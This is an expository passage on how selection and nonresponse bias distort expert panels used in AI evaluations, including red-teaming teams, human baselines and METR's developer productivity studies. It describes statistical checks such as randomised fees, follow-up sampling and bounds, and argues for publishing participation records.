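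It would also help if the confidentiality agreement stated that testers may talk about how the work affected them, as long as they leave out prompts and findings, and if the contract let them stop a session without giving a reason and still receive the fee for it. Bounty programs cannot offer this last protection, since a hunter who stops early gets nothing.

### Warning signs to track each round

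*Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel* (Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dissatisfaction may be an early sign that a panel member is about to leave. An evaluator can ask specialists one question about their satisfaction at the end of each round and combine the answers with records it already has.

| Sign | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slower return of work than most members | Predicted loss in MABEL | A phone call from the person's usual contact |
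| Feels burdened after a round | Predicted loss for at least three further rounds in one survey | Offer a shorter assignment |
| First round just finished | About a fifth left at this point in three panels | Ask what to change before the next invitation |
| New job or address | Predicted loss in MABEL | Update contact details and check the new employer's rules |
| Missed a round | About a quarter to a third returned the next year in MABEL | Treat it as a pause and keep inviting them |
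| Poor sleep, or dread of the next session | Reported by red teamers, but untested as a predictor | A break on full pay and independent support |

Members should be able to report the last sign to someone who does not decide their future work, because otherwise few will admit to it.

These signs are too weak to justify dropping anyone. Among the slowest quarter of doctors in MABEL, nearly four in five still took part the next year. At that rate, about two of the ten slowest members in a panel of 40 would leave, and calling all ten takes an afternoon.

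After each round, the evaluator should also check how departures have changed the panel. It can compare the last scores and ratings of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. If three of the four best attackers or all the sceptics have left, it should look for similar people before the next model arrives and say in its report that the panel has changed.

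## How results depend on who volunteers

When specialists leave a panel, the evaluator can use their earlier scores to judge how losing them affects the results, but it has no scores from people who never answered the invitation. How much those people could have changed a result depends on how many there are and how much they differ from those who took part.

### The size of the error

The average for everyone an evaluator set out to measure is a weighted mix of two averages, one for participants and one for nonparticipants. Subtracting that overall average from the participants' average gives the nonresponse bias, the selection bias that comes from people not taking part:

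bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of participants − mean of nonparticipants)

For a test score, the response rate in this formula should count only people who finished, because someone who agrees and then drops out leaves no score. In the earlier virology example, 15 of 50 people finished and scored 20 points more than the others would have, so the bias is 0.70 × 20, or 14 points.

A low response rate does little harm if respondents and nonrespondents are alike. The bias is only 1.9 points with a 5% response rate and a two-point difference between the groups, but 8 points with a 60% response rate and a 20-point difference. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 59 studies that could compare the two groups, for example through official records. They found that the response rate was a weak predictor of the bias, which often differed widely between questions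 in the same survey. A later study, *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias*, also starts from the theory that bias depends on how closely willingness to respond is related to what is being measured.

The reason people decline matters as much as how many do. Virologists who distrust AI companies may be just as skilled in the laboratory as their colleagues but more worried about what a model could do. A panel of 15 people that lacks them could give a fair baseline for laboratory skill but a skewed risk rating.

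### Which way the error runs

| Task | Who stays away | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking safeguards | The best attackers | Safeguards look stronger than they are |
| Human baseline | The ablest specialists | The baseline is too low, so the model looks better than experts |
| Human baseline | The weakest specialists | The baseline is too high, so the model looks worse |
| Judging risk | People who think models are of little use | The model looks more dangerous |
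| Judging risk | People who fear AI and will not work for its makers | The model looks less dangerous |

The bias formula works for averages, but a team breaks a safeguard if any one member succeeds, so losing a few people can matter much more. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator can choose from 40 security researchers who work independently. Three each have a 50% chance of breaking a certain safeguard, and the other 37 each have a 2% chance. A team of ten that includes those three has an 89% chance of breaking the safeguard. If the three decline, a team of ten has an 18% chance. The second team could easily report that the safeguard held, and its members' CVs might look much the same as the first team's.

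Who volunteers can push a panel's risk ratings up or down. Suppose half of 40 chemists would rate a model's help with a weapon at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the other half would rate it at 1, for an average of 2. If 60% of the high raters and 20% of the low raters take part, the panel's average is 2.5. If the shares are reversed, it is 1.5. An evaluator cannot predict the direction just by knowing that critics of AI stayed away, because some critics think the models are useless and others think they are dangerous.

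### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR, the evaluation organisation that cut its pay rate after a 2025 trial, had selection problems so serious that it redesigned its research. In the trial, METR paid 16 experienced open-source programmers $150 an hour and measured how AI tools affected their speed. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

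In August 2025 METR began a second study with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR now paid participants $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explained why the new data were unreliable.

Many programmers had come to depend on AI agents. A growing share said they did not want to do half their work without them, and some refused to take part in METR's study. Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers METR surveyed said they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The study was therefore losing the programmers who expected the most from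 AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

METR (2026) reported separate estimates for returning and new programmers:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returned for the second study | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New to the second study | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

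AI seems to have slowed the returning programmers down at first and sped them up later. The tools had improved, but the ten who returned were also the ones still willing to work without AI half the time. The later intervals for returning and new programmers both include zero, and they overlap so much that the data do not establish any difference between the two groups.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these figures. It also says that selection seems to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the error. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI likely helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

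Random assignment did not solve the problem, because METR could assign only the tasks that programmers submitted. For those tasks, the comparison between working with and without AI was fair at the start, but it did not cover the tasks programmers withheld. Some programmers then made the comparison less fair by not finishing tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI looked faster than it was, and AI looked less useful than it was.

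Task times were also hard to measure, because programmers often turned to something else while an agent worked and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR believes most of them came from programmers' rising expectations of AI, and that the lower rate probably contributed. It cannot measure the two effects separately because everyone in the second study got the lower rate. If it had randomly offered half the candidates $50 and half $150, it could have seen how many more agreed at the higher rate and whether their results differed.

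In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing people and tasks might matter. Over the whole sample, AI cut the time per task by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer whom AI helped most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the people and tasks were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the data, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and does not present the figure as a correction, but it shows that plausible guesses about who is missing can more than triple the result.

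METR's possible remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and giving everyone the same task. It has since piloted a design in which participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the pilot doesn't show how either model compares with unaided work.

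Evaluators who need a human baseline cannot copy this design, because a baseline should exclude AI. With AI banned, they may lose the specialists who use it most, as METR did. Evaluators should ask anyone who declines whether the ban was the reason. A short session, or a higher fee for working without AI, might keep some of these specialists.

### Pay can change who answers

The physician payment trials showed that money can raise response, and a survey of American dentists suggests that it can also bring in people with different opinions. Pollack, Pereyra and colleagues (2014) used the survey in *Dentists' willingness to provide expanded HIV screening in oral health care settings* to study whether dentists would offer their patients rapid HIV tests. *Dentists' Self-Perceived Role in Offering Tobacco Cessation Services* (Jannat-Khah, McNeely and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers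 put $10 in cash in the first mailing and raised the payment to $20, $50 and then $100 in later rounds. By the end, 1,802 dentists had answered, or 70.7% of those eligible.

Parish, Feaster and colleagues (2023) report in *Health Care Provider Stigma Toward Patients With Substance Use Disorders* that dentists who answered only when the payment was larger were significantly less likely to see expanded HIV screening as part of their job. If the organisers had stopped after offering the first $10, they would have overestimated dentists' enthusiasm for screening.

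The money may not have made the difference. Every dentist went through the same sequence of offers, so anyone who answered at $100 had also ignored more letters. Busy dentists might be both slow to answer and unwilling to take on extra screening, whatever the payment. Parish and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in a later survey of doctors and dentists. They randomly offered nonrespondents either $100 or $150 during the same round of phone calls, so timing could not explain a difference between the two groups.

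A virologist who thinks testing chatbots is a waste of time may need a higher fee to take part. A panel recruited for little or no pay will over-represent people who already believe the work matters, and who may also be more inclined to believe the model is dangerous.

### Randomising the offer

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, used this effect of payment to test for bias. An organiser randomly divides invitees into groups, which therefore differ only by chance, and offers each group a different payment. If the people who take part are no different from those who don't, the average answer should be the same in every group, even though more people respond to the larger offer. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one group's answers are biased.

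For a survey about work during the first Covid lockdown, Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. Some were offered no payment, while others were offered a 1% to 10% chance of winning a card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no offer, 47.5% with a low chance of winning, and 51.6% with a high one.

Of those offered nothing, 7.5% said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with a high chance of winning. The people the offer drew in must therefore also have been very different from those who would have answered anyway. Dutz and colleagues estimate that about 32% of those drawn in had lost their jobs or been furloughed, compared with 3.4% of the others.

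Such a result can't be checked in most surveys, but Norway has official records of everyone's earnings and employment. Average monthly earnings before the lockdown were $3,096. Participants who had been offered nothing earned about $570 more than that. Offering a high chance of winning raised the response rate but made the bias worse, since those participants earned about $930 more than the average.

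The error was large enough to hide the effect of the lockdown. Among participants with a high chance of winning, 58% had a job afterwards. Comparing this with the true rate of 57% before the lockdown would suggest that employment had barely changed, when it had fallen by about seven points.

The usual correction is to give more weight to participants from groups that responded less. If young men are half as likely to answer as everyone else, each young man who answers counts twice. Dutz and colleagues weighted by age, sex, immigration status and years of schooling, and separately by features of each person's municipality. Most of the bias remained, and it sometimes grew. In the group with the highest response rate, the unweighted estimate of the share of people who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high. After weighting by personal traits, it was 4.6 points too high. More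 elaborate methods, including machine learning, did no better.

Weighting works only if participants and non-participants with the same visible traits would give similar answers. In Norway, the people drawn in by the offer did not clearly differ from other participants in age, sex, immigration status or schooling, but their working lives were very different. An evaluator can weight virologists by seniority, country and type of employer, but these traits don't measure how good someone is at finding the fault in an experiment. Weighting a small panel also makes its results less precise. If one senior virologist stands in for ten who declined, a single unusually poor performance can shift the baseline for the whole panel.

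### A baseline with two fees

Suppose an evaluator invites 400 virologists to take a test, offering a low fee to a random 200 and a high fee to the rest. (The numbers are invented.) At the low fee, 10% take part and score 30% on average. At the high fee, 25% take part and score 24% on average.

The high-fee group should contain the same 10% who would have come for the low fee, plus another 15% whom the extra money drew in. Their average follows from the two results:

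(0.25 × 24 − 0.10 × 30) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10) = 20%

Twenty virologists finished the test at the low fee and 50 at the high fee. Twenty of those 50 would have taken part for the low fee and average 30%, so the other 30 must average 20% to bring the group's average down to 24%. The virologists most willing to take part are therefore better at the test, and a baseline from the low fee alone would probably be too high.

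This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The evaluator assigns the fees at random, and colleagues do not find out about each other's offers and decline because of them.
- Everyone who would take part for the low fee would also take part for the high one. This could fail if a very generous offer looks suspicious.
- The fee changes who takes part but not how well they do.

The last assumption is the weakest. Dutz and colleagues could check it for factual questions and found that 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the official records. But a test score also depends on effort. If the higher fee raises scores by making people work harder, the virologists it drew in would have scored below 20% if paid the low fee.

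Even if all the assumptions hold, the result describes only the 25% of virologists who would take part for the high fee. Extending the trend to the rest is unreliable. Keen virologists average 30% and less keen ones 20%, so those who refused both offers might score lower still, but a straight line through the two averages puts the average for all virologists at −6%, which is impossible. In Norway, the same method gave an estimate that 77% of adults had a job before the lockdown, which was 20 points too high.

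Dutz and colleagues explain this failure by distinguishing people who see an invitation and decline from people who never see it. The larger offer brought in people who tended to earn more than other participants, while reminders brought in people who earned less. A trend based on payment alone therefore goes in the wrong direction for people who missed the emails. The model's estimates came closer to the official records when it used both payments and reminders.

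Some virologists will refuse an evaluator's offer, and others will never open the email. The evaluator should record which happened whenever it can, and try phoning them as well as offering a higher fee.

A test with two fees also needs far more people than most evaluators have. Of 20 finishers, about six would come from the low-fee group and 14 from the high-fee group. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the six-point difference between the groups has a 95% interval from roughly −9 to 21. The evaluator could not tell whether the keen virologists were better, worse or the same. The evaluator would need about 240 finishers and nearly 1,400 invitations to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference.

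No narrow specialty has that many people. Even in Norway, with more than 9,000 people invited online, the 32% estimate for job losses has a 95% interval from about 12% to 53%. Randomised fees still cost little to include when an evaluator recruits from a large field, such as security, or when several evaluators can pool their results. Simpler checks are more useful in a field of 200.

### Checks that work with small groups

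The most informative check is to follow up a random sample of the people who did not take part. In the example with 50 virologists, 35 are missing. The evaluator could choose ten of them at random, telephone each one, and offer a much higher fee for a shorter version of the test. If eight agree and average 35%, the estimate for all 50 is 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 35, or 39.5%, instead of the 50% that the finishers averaged. This estimate could still be about eight points too high or too low, and the two who refused again might differ from the eight who agreed. But it is probably closer to the truth than the evaluator would get by emailing all 35 again, and it takes much less effort.

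The sample has to be random, because the people the evaluator knows best may not be typical of the group. The short version should use questions from the full test so that the evaluator can compare scores on the same questions.

Evaluators can compare early and late joiners without collecting new data, because they already have the joining dates. If virologists who answered the first email average 34% and those who needed three reminders average 22%, those who never answered may well differ from both groups. The method assumes that late joiners resemble people who never join. This assumption can fail, as it did in Norway, where reminders and money brought in opposite kinds of people. A gap between early and late joiners is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a panel without one may still be unrepresentative.

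An evaluator can also report bounds, the lowest and highest results that the missing people could produce. If 30% of virologists finish and average 50%, and the rest could score anything from 0% to 100%, the average for everyone lies between 15% and 85%. These bounds assume nothing about how the missing virologists would score, but they are too wide to be much use. In Norway, similar bounds put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%, a range that included the true figure of 57% but would not have helped the government make policy. An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that the missing virologists would average between 20% and 60%. The range is then 29% to 57%, and readers who disagree with the assumption can substitute their own.

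It is often clearer to calculate what the missing people would have to score to reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 45%, five points below the finishers. If the 35 missing virologists would have averaged less than about 43%, the model beats the group as a whole. That is only seven points below the finishers, so the evaluator should not claim that experts are better than the model. By contrast, o3's lead of about 22 points on the Virology Capabilities Test is hard to explain by selection alone, because the virologists missing from that baseline would have had to average more than 43.8%, about twice the score of those who took part.

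Some evaluators try to strengthen the human baseline, as Jaffe and Sherburn did by paying experts to prepare and using a best-attempt baseline. They also chose experts whose research was directly related to the tasks, some of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. These steps make a model less likely to outperform the experts because they were unprepared, but they cannot replace an outstanding expert who declined to take part.

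None of these checks works well for attacks, because nobody can set a sensible upper limit on what a missing hacker might have found. An evaluator can report who tried, for how long, and which of the people it most wanted did not take part. For example, "the safeguard held against twelve researchers for 300 hours" is easier to defend than "the safeguard is robust".

### What to publish, and what developers disclose

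Readers can do much of this analysis themselves if the evaluator publishes a record of participation. For an invented baseline, it might look like this:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invited | 120 |
| Did not reply | 66 |
| Declined | 24 |
| Agreed | 30 |
| Failed the checks or could not get a contract | 8 |
| Started | 22 |
| Finished | 18 |

The response rate is 25% and the completion rate is 82%, but the evaluator has scores from only 15% of the people it invited. The record should also give the fee, the number of reminders, any ban on AI, and the main reasons for declining. If eleven people declined because of their employers' rules and seven because of the ban on AI, the two groups would raise different concerns about the results. In a small field, a list of reasons could identify individuals, so the evaluator should combine any category of only one or two people with another.

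A developer can meet the minimum standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by reporting the number of participants and their qualifications, without indicating how many people declined to take part. The audit in *HumanVQA* covered 14 details of each benchmark but had no separate field for how many people were invited or declined. All but two of the benchmarks with a human baseline gave a numerical score, so readers usually got the result without the information they would need to judge it.

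METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts, and METR warned that the results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias. At a 2% response rate, the average among respondents differs from the average for everyone emailed by 98% of the gap between respondents and non-respondents. METR's staff also gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, so the overall average depends on how many of them are included.

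For comparison, METR notes that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the one for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. A count of replies is more informative when readers know how many people saw the question. If 150 people saw a poll, 130 replies would leave little room for bias, but they would leave a great deal if 2,000 people saw it.

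Anthropic came closer to a full record for its 2024 jailbreak bounty by publishing how many people applied, were invited and became active. Developers' general safety policies are unlikely to make such disclosure routine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and much of the policies' wording was too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

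Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey research in five leading economics journals and found that nearly half of the papers did not discuss nonresponse bias, even though surveys that researchers ran themselves missed half of their intended sample on average. AI evaluators have less excuse for this omission, because they invite dozens of people instead of thousands and usually know each of them by name. They could record who declined and why in a spreadsheet, which they should start before sending the first invitation because these details may be forgotten six months later.
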